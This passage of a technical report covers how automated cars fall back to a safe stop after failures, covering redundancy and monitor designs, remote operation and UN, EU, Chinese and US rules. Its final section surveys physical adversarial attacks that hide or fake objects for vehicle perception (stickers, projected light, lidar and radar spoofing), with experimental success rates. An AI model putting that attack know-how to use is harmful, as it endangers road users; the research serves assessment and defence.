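On a straight road, a straight stop and a stop that follows the lane may end in the same place, but few roads are straight enough at speed. If the example car is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane on a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, which is gentle for a motorway, and brakes at 4 m/s² while travelling straight on, it crosses the lane boundary after about 40 m, less than two seconds after it starts to brake. It stops about 3 m from the middle of the lane. From 5 m/s (18 km/h), the same deceleration stops the car in about 3 m, so a straight stop may be adequate for a slow shuttle.

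In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that braking without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", because a system can't minimise a risk it hasn't assessed. They cite the British guideline BSI Flex 1886, which calls stopping in a straight line "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". This conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which recognises the straight stop as a type of minimal risk manoeuvre. An assessor shouldn't accept a straight stop merely because the standard recognises it. The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable on the roads and at the speeds in the ODD.

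### What a remote operator can and can't do

A human outside the car can help in two ways. In *remote assistance*, the operator gives the ADS information or advice, such as a route around an obstacle, and the ADS drives. In *remote driving*, the operator steers and brakes in real time.

Remote assistance suits a car that has already stopped, or one that can wait safely for an answer. The operator has to find out why the car stopped, check whether the cause has gone, and decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place. For a car stranded in a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin see a strong case for moving it to the shoulder. But the connection could drop during the move, a faulty car could swerve into the next lane, and the movement could surprise drivers who expect the car to stay still.

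The operator also sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. One operator may be looking after several vehicles and have to make a difficult decision after a long period of monotony. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They base this on compiling nearly 30 reasons for an MRM and working through the consequences of five with at most eight participants, not on measuring how real operators perform.

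Remote help can't replace the fallback during the first seconds after a failure. If an operator needs 10 seconds to understand a scene, a car at 25 m/s travels 250 m before she can help. An operator also can't help a car that has lost its connection.

Companies often propose remote driving to get a car through places the ADS can't handle, such as roadworks. Brettin, Salem and colleagues point out that if the connection fails there, the operator can't control the car and the ADS is outside its ODD, so neither can perform a proper MRM. A second mobile network makes this less likely, but the manufacturer doesn't control the masts or how busy they are. The researchers would allow remote operation only where the car has a dedicated system that can perform an MRM without the operator.

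### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

After a fault, a *fail-safe* system stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe state, while a *fail-operational* system keeps working. A *fail-degraded* system also keeps working safely, but with reduced performance. An automated car needs a mixture of these, because for the vehicle to be fail-safe at 25 m/s, its brakes, steering and some of its perception must be at least fail-degraded so that they can bring it to its stopping place.

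Brettin, Salem and colleagues adopt these definitions. Under them, a car that stops where the remaining risk is unacceptable has failed unsafely, even if every component worked as specified.

The standards are less clear about which part of the car should perform the stop. ISO describes the MRM as a function of the ADS, not a separate system. If the ADS is too badly damaged to control the car, a vehicle function outside the ADS brings the car to a controlled stop. This is called a "failure mitigation strategy". Brettin, Salem and colleagues want a dedicated system for the MRM itself. The hardware may differ little, because an ADS can include a backup computer. But the distinction affects which requirements apply to that computer, so a safety case should state whether the backup is part of the ADS.

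### A duplicate channel

The simplest way to keep driving after a failure is to install a second copy of the perception, planning and control chain. Each chain is called a *channel*. Comparing two identical channels can show that one is wrong but not which one, unless each can diagnose its own faults. With three channels, a voter can follow the majority. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, cite the Boeing 777's flight controls as an example of triple redundancy, which they say is too expensive for automated cars.

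Running copies of the same model on separate chips protects well against random hardware faults, because two chips rarely fail at the same time. But the copies all repeat the model's errors, as the two cores of a lockstep computer would, so a vote among them doesn't reveal those errors.

### A diverse channel

In a diverse design, the fallback does the same job in a different way. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW system with a nominal channel and a fallback channel, each able to carry out the driving task. The fallback channel has its own sensors and a single computer for the driving strategy, and it stays ready while the nominal channel drives. Both channels have brakes and power steering, but only the nominal channel has the drive unit.

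This saves money but limits the choice of manoeuvres. A car running on the fallback channel alone can steer and brake but can't apply power. If it starts coasting at 25 m/s and loses 0.5 m/s every second, it can travel at most 625 m, and the last part will be very slow. It couldn't reach a shoulder 800 m away, although the time limit for emergency operation might allow it.

Two channels also need logic that decides which one controls the car. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a similar system with a primary and a backup subsystem, whose logic selects one of three fallback modes depending on which control unit or subsystem has failed. Designers use this logic to avoid duplicating everything, but a mistake in it can disable a car in which both channels work. Both papers therefore apply formal verification, a mathematical check of every state that a model of the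 system can reach.

### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

The *simplex* architecture pairs a complex controller with a much simpler one that developers can verify thoroughly. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) quotes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". The complex controller drives as long as the simple controller could still recover from the current situation. In the closely related doer/checker design, the checker blocks or replaces any output from the complex component that looks unsafe.

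The switching rule is critical because the simple controller must receive control while it can still stop the car safely. For the example car approaching a stationary object, that means switching by the time 96 m remain, the stopping distance calculated above. A rule that required 96 m of empty road would be useless in traffic, since most cars at 90 km/h follow at less than that. A better rule accounts for the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If that vehicle travels at the same speed and can brake at up to 7 m/s², it needs 45 m to stop, so a gap of 51 m is enough. This rule requires the checker to measure the other vehicle's speed, for instance with radar. Each such refinement reduces unnecessary switching but makes the checker harder to verify.

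A checker for perception also needs its own way of perceiving the road. Czarnecki's group built a secondary path that doesn't use machine learning. It uses lidar to map the occupied space around the car, so it detects stationary obstacles without recognising them. This helps when the trained model misses a pedestrian, but the car may also brake for a harmless bag, which Czarnecki calls the "plastic bag" problem.

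Doer/checker designs depend heavily on the checker. Fu and colleagues object that the pattern assumes an ideal monitor, and propose several layers instead. A nominal channel handles normal driving. If it fails, a safety channel with fewer sensors and simpler algorithms manoeuvres the car, and if that fails too, an emergency channel stops the car without using any sensors. Each layer's monitors check those in the layers below, so the loss of a single monitor doesn't disable the fallback. They proved that a model of this design meets five safety requirements, including in cases with several simultaneous faults. The proof covers the switching between channels, but not whether the safety channel can detect a pedestrian in rain or whether stopping without sensors is safe.

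Architectures also differ in how often they interrupt the trip. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several in tests where the preferred channel made errors such as missing an object or planning a dangerous path. Every design except the one with a single channel detected the dangerous paths. The basic doer/checker then switched from its main channel to the fallback each time. A design that combined its channels' free-space estimates, using the more cautious one, could drive on after a missed object but still had to stop if the main planner chose an unsafe path. A second full planner avoids that stop but adds another complex component to assure. If stops are rare and the road has good shoulders, the basic design may be the better choice.

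### Shared causes that defeat redundancy

The benefit of a backup depends almost entirely on whether it fails for the same reasons as the main channel. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup must last one minute. If the failures are independent, the car loses both channels about 0.17 times in a billion hours (0.17 FIT). If 1% of the main channel's failures also disable the backup, those shared failures add 1,000 FIT, about 6,000 times the independent rate. A more reliable backup computer would hardly change this rate.

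| Shared cause | How it disables both channels | What reduces the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Neither model has seen a certain kind of road user | A channel without machine learning, and tests of how often both miss the same object |
| Power | One short circuit or voltage drop shuts down both | Separate supplies, with isolation between them |
| Weather | Fog weakens cameras and lidar together | Radar, a lower speed and an ODD that excludes dense fog |
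| Time base | A wrong clock misplaces objects in both | A second clock, and checks against measured motion |

The time base is easy to overlook. Fusion software uses time stamps to match measurements from different sensors and to allow for the car's own movement. At 25 m/s, a timing error of 0.1 seconds shifts the calculated position of a stationary object by 2.5 m. If both channels use the same clock, they can produce the same wrong position, and the error won't show up when their outputs are compared.

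Kröger and Brettin cite experience in nuclear power, where operators found that adding more identical equipment couldn't make vital safety systems reliable enough. They needed different designs, such as different diesel engines for emergency power. The equivalent for a car is a backup with different sensors and algorithms. But a dirty windscreen can impair both a camera and a lidar mounted behind it, and a different algorithm can't give the car more grip on ice.

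### Decisions for the 25 m/s car

Suppose the example car has several cameras, a lidar and radars, and its backup computer has a separate power supply and receives the lidar and radar data directly. The backup takes over in 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 10 m. A remote operator can help only after the car has stopped.

An alarm without a known cause is the hardest case. Most such alarms are false, so stopping each time would needlessly risk a rear-end collision, but ignoring them would make the monitor pointless. Slowing gently gives the car more time and shortens its stopping distance. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 78 m from 25 m/s. Meanwhile, the simple lidar check can be used to search for an obstacle the model has missed, although it may also miss one in heavy fog.

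Several cameras rarely fail together by chance, so losing all of them suggests a shared cause. The car should check whether that cause, such as a power fault or spray from a lorry, is also affecting the lidar before it relies on the lidar for a lane change.

| Event | What the car can still do | First choice | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one camera | Perceive most of the scene, perhaps at shorter range | Degraded mode: at a range of 60 m, slow to 19 m/s and leave at the next exit | Pull off the road |
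| Loss of all cameras | Detect obstacles with lidar and radar, but not read signs or traffic lights | Slow down and pull onto the shoulder, if lidar and radar cover the lanes it must cross | Stop in the lane at 2 to 4 m/s², depending on the view ahead |
| Monitor alarm without a known cause | Possibly everything | Slow gently to 20 m/s, leave a longer gap and compare the object list with lidar | If the alarm persists, pull off the road; if lidar finds an obstacle within braking distance, brake for it at once |
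| Loss of the main computer | Drive for a limited time on the backup | Pull onto the shoulder if the car can reach it within the 60-second limit | Stop in the lane, on the stored path if the backup can't locate the lane; stop straight ahead only if steering has also failed |

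## What the law requires of the fallback

The rules for a fallback depend on where the manufacturer sells the car and whether someone on board has to take over after a failure. UN Regulation No. 157 covers motorway systems with a driver who must be ready to take over, and an EU regulation covers vehicles that drive without one. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, cover both kinds of system. The older texts set a few numerical requirements for the stop, while the new ones leave most decisions to the manufacturer, who has to justify them in a safety case.

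### Regulation No. 157: at least ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation No. 157 has been in force since January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 features for motorways and similar roads. It initially allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. If it can foresee the problem, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. If the problem is a failure or an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver, and it must intensify the warning within four seconds.

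If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand starts. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally in its lane, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in those ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². Its perception therefore has to work for another 19 seconds and more than 500 m after the system determines that it can't continue. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study needed 25.7 seconds to take back control, by which time this car would already have stopped.

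After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the regulation lets the system start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder. An assessor should check which failures the manufacturer classifies as severe, because this determines whether the driver gets any time to take over.

### The EU rules for vehicles without a driver

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 15 September 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as automated valet parking.

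The automated driving system (ADS) must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain (ODD) or when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task. It must aim to perform one after a crash. Passengers must have a way to request a stop. If a failure doesn't significantly compromise the ADS, it only has to "respond safely". The regulation lists a lower maximum speed among the permitted responses, so a degraded mode is lawful inside the ODD.

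The boundary rule is stricter, and it affects how developers should write the ODD. Suppose the ODD of the 25 m/s example car includes fog with visibility of at least 100 m. If visibility falls to 60 m, the car must stop, even though it could still brake in time if it slowed to 19 m/s. To let it continue at 19 m/s, the developers have to include the thicker fog in the ODD with that speed limit and validate the car in those conditions.

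The ADS must also recognise the conditions that define its ODD and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. The regulation lists rain, snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and type of road. EU law therefore requires the on-board fog measurement that the BSI stop-sign example needs.

During the manoeuvre, the ADS must bring the car to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking traffic and the road into account. It must aim for a deceleration demand of no more than 4.0 m/s², except after a severe failure. If the brakes or steering have failed, the ADS must adapt the manoeuvre to what still works. It must also warn the passengers and other road users that the car is going to stop, for example with the hazard lights.

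The system has a target maximum of 4.0 m/s² for the deceleration it demands from the brakes. Staying within this target gives standing passengers and following drivers some protection, but it doesn't show that the car can stop before an obstacle, because stopping in time also depends on the car's speed and sensor range.

The car may leave its stopping place only after the ADS (through self-checks) or an operator (on board or remote) has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. This rule is more permissive than the one-way rule in ISO 23793-1.

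Remote operators may confirm a proposed manoeuvre while the car is stationary, or ask the ADS to move the car to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, but the ADS must do the driving. The remote driving that some companies propose for roadworks doesn't meet this requirement.

These duties cover more than hardware failures. The regulation requires functional safety and "operational safety", which it defines to include hazards from false or missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse. In substance, this makes SOTIF a legal requirement. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians, and the manufacturer has to derive its own acceptance criteria.

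### Tests for valet parking since March 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026. It left the general fallback duties unchanged and added an annex on valet parking to prepare for lifting the annual limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type for that use.

A car that is parking itself may drive at no more than 30 km/h. It must go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) if it detects misuse or damage to itself. If a brief positioning error makes it appear to have left the car park, it may continue. This exception prevents needless stops, but it works only if the car can confirm its true position soon afterwards.

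The annex also contains some unusually concrete perception tests. In one, while the car is driving, the tester covers the sensors that monitor its path. In another, the tester cuts the data connection to a sensor the car needs. A third places objects in the car's path that are hard to detect because of their uniform surface, weak contrast or reflectivity. The car must react safely in each case, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

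The disconnected sensor tests the car's health checks, and the covered one tests its blockage check or its comparison between sensors. The difficult objects test whether the car can compensate for its sensors' limits when every sensor works.

Stopping is also easiest during parking. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 km/h stops in 8.7 m, and the vehicles around it are moving slowly.

### Two new instruments and their dates

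Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 contain largely the same technical rules but belong to different treaties. The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement, which provides for common technical rules without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 agreement.

News reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month". In CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a secretary of GRVA, the responsible UN working party, expected them to take effect in January 2027.

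In a treaty notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) set out when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force six months later, about 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object. At least 13 would have to object, which is unlikely because the June vote was unanimous. A country can also accept the regulation but notify the UN that it won't apply it from the date it enters into force.

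GTR No. 26 has no comparable date for manufacturers. The June vote established it, but each country must still put it into national law. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that a country may adopt all or parts of a GTR, and must tell the UN forum why if it can't adopt one. The law firm Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards "in the coming years" (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

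### What counts as a mitigated risk condition

The EU regulation defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The two UN texts of 2026 use the term *mitigated risk condition* instead. The new term is weaker, because a system can reduce a risk without bringing it to the lowest level available.

The UN rules set out when the car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state looks like, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of regulatory papers. The draft says the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake, and perhaps its hazard lights, on. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

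A car that stops in the fast lane and one that finds a parking space would both have reached a mitigated risk condition, although the risks differ greatly. Before the regulation, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already criticised the corresponding term in SAE's taxonomy as ambiguous.

In an April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued for a firmer reading, under which every feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. ISO 23793-1 allows a car to break a traffic rule to stop safely, so a manufacturer that plans to stop in the lane should explain why no lawful place is within reach.

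### Who has to act, and when

The UN rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before it hands over. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. A feature that doesn't need a fallback user must do this without help. The car must also manage the boundary of its ODD, going to a mitigated risk condition where necessary.

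The drafters removed a passage of guidance on how fallback differs between the two types because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group hadn't fully explored the question.

In late September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of changes to the text (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They point out that it doesn't clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Under Regulation No. 157, an assessor can time the ten seconds because they run from the start of the transition demand. An assessor can't time a handover without a defined start.

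Their proposals would require the car to abandon the handover and fall back if the user isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out. This time limit would vary with the situation. If the time is too short for any handover, the car would have to fall back at once. The car could also retake control from a user who starts to drive unsafely, a case in which Regulation No. 157's waiting time does not help.

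A separate British paper for the same meeting suggests considering new requirements for cars when expected remote support doesn't arrive. These would affect any fleet that relies on remote operators to free stranded cars.

The GTR still has one figure for the fallback. In an amendment of May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a table in Annex 5 gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² beside the fallback to a mitigated risk condition. Another table in that annex lists the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, so the figure is probably a scenario parameter rather than a general limit on every stop.

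### Safety management and the safety case

The new rules set requirements for the manufacturer's processes and evidence instead of detailed test limits. The manufacturer needs an audited *safety management system*, which is the organisation and processes it uses to control safety from design to the end of a vehicle's life. It also needs a safety case for each feature. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the way a manufacturer shows that it has defined its safety objectives, dealt with the hazards and validated the ADS for its intended use.

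An authority may therefore ask why the example car stops in the lane after losing all its cameras, and expect evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It can also run its own tests to confirm the claims. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

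According to another British paper, from September 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A manufacturer and an authority could therefore disagree about whether a fallback duty needs separate evidence.

### Which failed fallbacks a manufacturer must report

According to Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, the draft GTR provided for three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. The listed occurrences include an ADS failing "to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary".

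In an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE notes that this item requires no report if the car reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place, or if it comes into conflict with other road users on the way. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe stopping place.

Suppose the example car loses its main computer and stops in the fast lane just past a bend. Three drivers swerve and miss it. The car has reached its mitigated risk condition, so this item requires no report. If a lorry hits the car and injures someone, the manufacturer will probably have to report the crash as a separate occurrence. If one such stop in 100 ended in a crash, the authority would receive a report of that one and no reports of the other 99 under this item.

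One argument for the narrow rule is that, without a definition of an unsafe place, manufacturers would each apply a wider duty differently, and their numbers wouldn't be comparable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, already considers the thresholds too broad. It objects that "medical attention" could include someone getting a bandage at a pharmacy, and that minor sensor damage may be enough to get a car towed.

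Requiring manufacturers to report every fallback with its position, cause and duration would be simpler and would avoid the problem of definition, because the authority could judge the places itself. Consumer Reports asks for something similar in the United States. It wants reports to state whether the ADS initiated a minimal risk condition, and it also wants data on miles driven so that regulators can calculate rates.

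The later documents don't appear to have closed the gap. The final amendments of June 2026 changed the fallback requirements and the data recording, but their published summary lists no change to this reporting item. In September, the UK still listed reporting after a mitigated risk condition, and the definition of that term, as open questions. The guidance isn't final either. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

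A pattern of bad stops might still be reportable as a performance problem. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers such problems when they present an unreasonable risk or go beyond expected variability. However, the proposal deletes a reference to reduced safety margins, which would describe a dangerous stop without a crash.

The recording requirements are less of a problem than the reporting requirements. The EU regulation requires the car to record the start of every MRM and the moment the car reaches its minimal risk condition, each with the time, the GPS position and, as appropriate, the reason. An investigator with these data can see where the car stopped. The GTR adds camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event. A gentle stop from 25 m/s takes 12.5 seconds, so images triggered by the start of such a stop would end before the car came to rest.

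### China and the United States

China's representative welcomed the UN texts in January 2026 but said that more work was needed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that she described a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a fallback designed for the GTR will be enough in China. The 1998 agreement also doesn't require China to recognise foreign approvals.

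The United States has no federal standard for the fallback of an automated vehicle. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and NHTSA checks compliance and investigates defects after the vehicles are on sale. NHTSA could treat a fallback that regularly left cars in dangerous places as a safety defect, but only after someone had noticed the pattern. It requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but not of stops that don't lead to a crash.

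NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year of public comment on a list of possible chapters. One covers system capabilities and *behavioural competencies*, the driving skills an ADS should be able to demonstrate. Others cover remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and driverless deployment. None is named after the fallback, so guidance on it may be spread over several chapters.

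The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the GTR's version of behavioural competency has no clear way to be measured and no criterion for passing. A criterion for a fallback could require a car that loses its front camera at 90 km/h to stop in its lane within a set distance in 19 of 20 trials. Neither the GTR nor NHTSA has set a criterion like this so far.

### Fixed numbers or a safety case

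Numerical limits also suit US law, which requires federal standards to be objective so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies. A limit of 4 m/s² meets this requirement, but "the safest possible place" doesn't, because two competent engineers could defend different choices. The Alliance added that rules about a manufacturer's internal processes don't set a minimum level of performance and that outside review doesn't remove the subjective judgement, though it still supported adopting the GTR.

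An assessor can measure whether a car meets a numerical limit, and every manufacturer has to meet the same one. But the right value depends on things like how closely other drivers follow and how far ahead the car's sensors can detect. A manufacturer's cars could also meet the limit on every stop and still stop in bad places.

A safety case can take account of the road, the remaining sensors and the traffic, but it can also contain errors that a reader won't notice. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation it could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the car is safe enough.

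The Alliance and Consumer Reports agree that the benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" is too vague without measurable criteria. The benchmark is especially hard to apply to a fallback, because no human driver has to bring a car to a stop by radar after losing their sight at 90 km/h.

The EU combines the two approaches, which is probably the most useful option for an assessor. It sets figures for what a test track can measure and requires an argument for the choice of stopping place, which a track can't reproduce. The valet-parking tests go further by specifying how perception should fail. Similar tests for motorway speeds would give assessors a minimum standard that the 2026 UN texts leave to each safety case.

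| Regime | Status in October 2026 | When the car must stop itself | Fixed numbers | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since January 2021 | The driver doesn't respond, or a severe failure occurs | Wait of at least 10 s; aim of at most 4 m/s² | Showing which failures are severe |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 15 September 2022 | At the ODD boundary, after a failure that prevents driving, and after a crash | Aim of at most 4 m/s²; 6 km/h when an operator has the car moved afterwards | The safest possible place; the acceptance criteria |
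| EU valet-parking annex | In force since 24 March 2026 | As above, and after recognised misuse or damage | At most 30 km/h | The safety distance and the smallest object the car must detect |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due in force about 30 January 2027 | When it can't continue safely and no fallback user takes over | No general limit on the stop | The manoeuvre and end position, justified in the safety case |
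| GTR No. 26 | Established 24 June 2026; needs national law | As for Regulation No. 185 | 4 m/s² in an annex table | As for Regulation No. 185 |
| China | National regulation based on the draft GTR | The GTR draft is the starting point | More detailed than the GTR | Less than under the GTR, to judge by the added detail |
| United States | No federal fallback standard; voluntary guidance under revision | No specific federal duty | None | The whole fallback, subject to defect law |

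## What attacks on perception have achieved in experiments

In one of the EU's valet-parking tests, a tester covers a sensor and the car has to react safely. Someone who wants to cause a crash can make a subtler change that leaves every sensor working and the object list looking normal. Researchers have hidden pedestrians and cars from real perception systems this way, in one case at 60 km/h. But many published attacks only fool a model on single images and would not change how a car drives, so an assessor has to check what each experiment measured.

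### Why small, chosen changes can mislead a model

A detection model calculates its confidence from all the pixel values in an image. Suppose, as a simplification, that the confidence score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, and each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Random noise that changes every value by 0.01 mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can change each value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, which lowers it by 10, a thousand times as much.

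Real networks aren't simple sums, but they often behave like one for small changes. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, suggest that the weakness may come from this structure and not only from poor training, in which case more data may not remove it. A low miss rate in ordinary tests also offers little reassurance about attacks, because a model that misses one stop sign in 1,000 by chance may miss every sign that someone has altered to fool it.

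An attacker on the street can't adjust every pixel, so she has to make a large change to a small area, for example with a sticker. The change has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. It is easiest to design in a *white-box* attack, where she knows the model. In a *black-box* attack she doesn't, so she typically designs the change on a similar model and hopes that it also works on the target.

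Some attacks don't depend on a weakness in the model. If a laser erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, no software can recognise the pedestrian from that data.

### What attackers can change, and with what effect

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey), sorted 48 studies into 20 attack methods. Most of the studies attacked a single type of sensor. A simpler classification uses what the attacker alters:

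| What the attacker alters | Effects that researchers have reported |
|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | Stickers hide a stop sign or change how a model reads a speed limit; posters create a sign that isn't there; a patch on the road shifts the detected lane |
| Light reaching the camera | Projected patterns mislead a tracker; a roadside flashlight corrupts the map that a car builds as it drives |
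| Lidar returns | Laser pulses erase a pedestrian or add a wall; mirrors do either without a laser |
| Radar returns | Transmitted signals create a false object; reflecting surfaces hide a real one |

Hiding an object threatens the example car's first safety goal, braking in time, and making the car detect an object that isn't there threatens the second, not braking hard without cause. Attacks can also give the car a false position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lidar spoofing, which sends false laser pulses to a lidar, to create position errors of more than 4.2 m, over a lane's width.

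Early work concentrated on signs and lane markings. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In 2021, researchers attacked a production lane-centring system with a patch disguised as dirt on the road. According to the project summary *SecureNN Design of Secured Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time in less than a second, before a supervising driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react could intervene.

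### Traffic signs on production cars

The broadest test on commercial vehicles gave much weaker results than the earlier papers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 towards stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers from three published black-box attacks. Each attack had two versions, designed on different recognition models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version.

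In 28 of the 30 cases, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original papers' results were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% did.

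Three runs per combination is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. But all 84 runs across the 28 combinations failed, so probably few of the attacks work that often on these cars.

The researchers found a partial explanation in how the cars remember signs. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, but a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

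If the approach consists of ten stretches with independent results, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of stretches hides it for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A fake sign that fools the car in 10% of stretches fools it at least once 65% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks on this basis, some reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

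But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't keep detected signs in memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed to recognize the sign in two attacks did keep them in memory. In those two cases, the stickers must have kept the car from detecting the sign at any point in its approach.

The test counted an attack as successful if the sign didn't appear on the driver's display, which doesn't show that the car would have driven through a junction. The cars also travelled at only 5 mph (8 km/h), which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 m. At 30 mph they would have had less than four seconds, so hiding a sign for the whole approach might be easier at normal speed.

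### Why fooling a model often doesn't endanger the car

A successful attack on one image, like an ordinary perception error, may have no effect on the car's driving. Most attack research hasn't tested whether it does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on AI in autonomous driving, found that 74.6% of studies evaluated only the AI component. It also cites a finding that an attack can succeed on up to 98% of images and still not affect tracking.

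In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether altered stop signs that fool a detector also make a car fail to stop. They filmed the signs from 45 m down to 4 m and recorded how often four common detectors recognised them at each distance. They then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard control software. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the five attacks made the simulated car drive past the stop line in any of ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

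The 71.2% is the average share of images in which the detector missed the altered sign, taken over nine distance ranges. The same average for an ordinary stop sign is 66%, because this detector never recognised one beyond 20 m, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector recognised the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. To interpret an attack's success rate, an assessor needs to know how often the model fails without the attack.

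The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide to brake. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points. The original attacks had failed largely because their designers had ignored the rest of the vehicle, a mistake an attacker can correct.

Tracking, fusion and maps each provide some protection, but all three have gaps:

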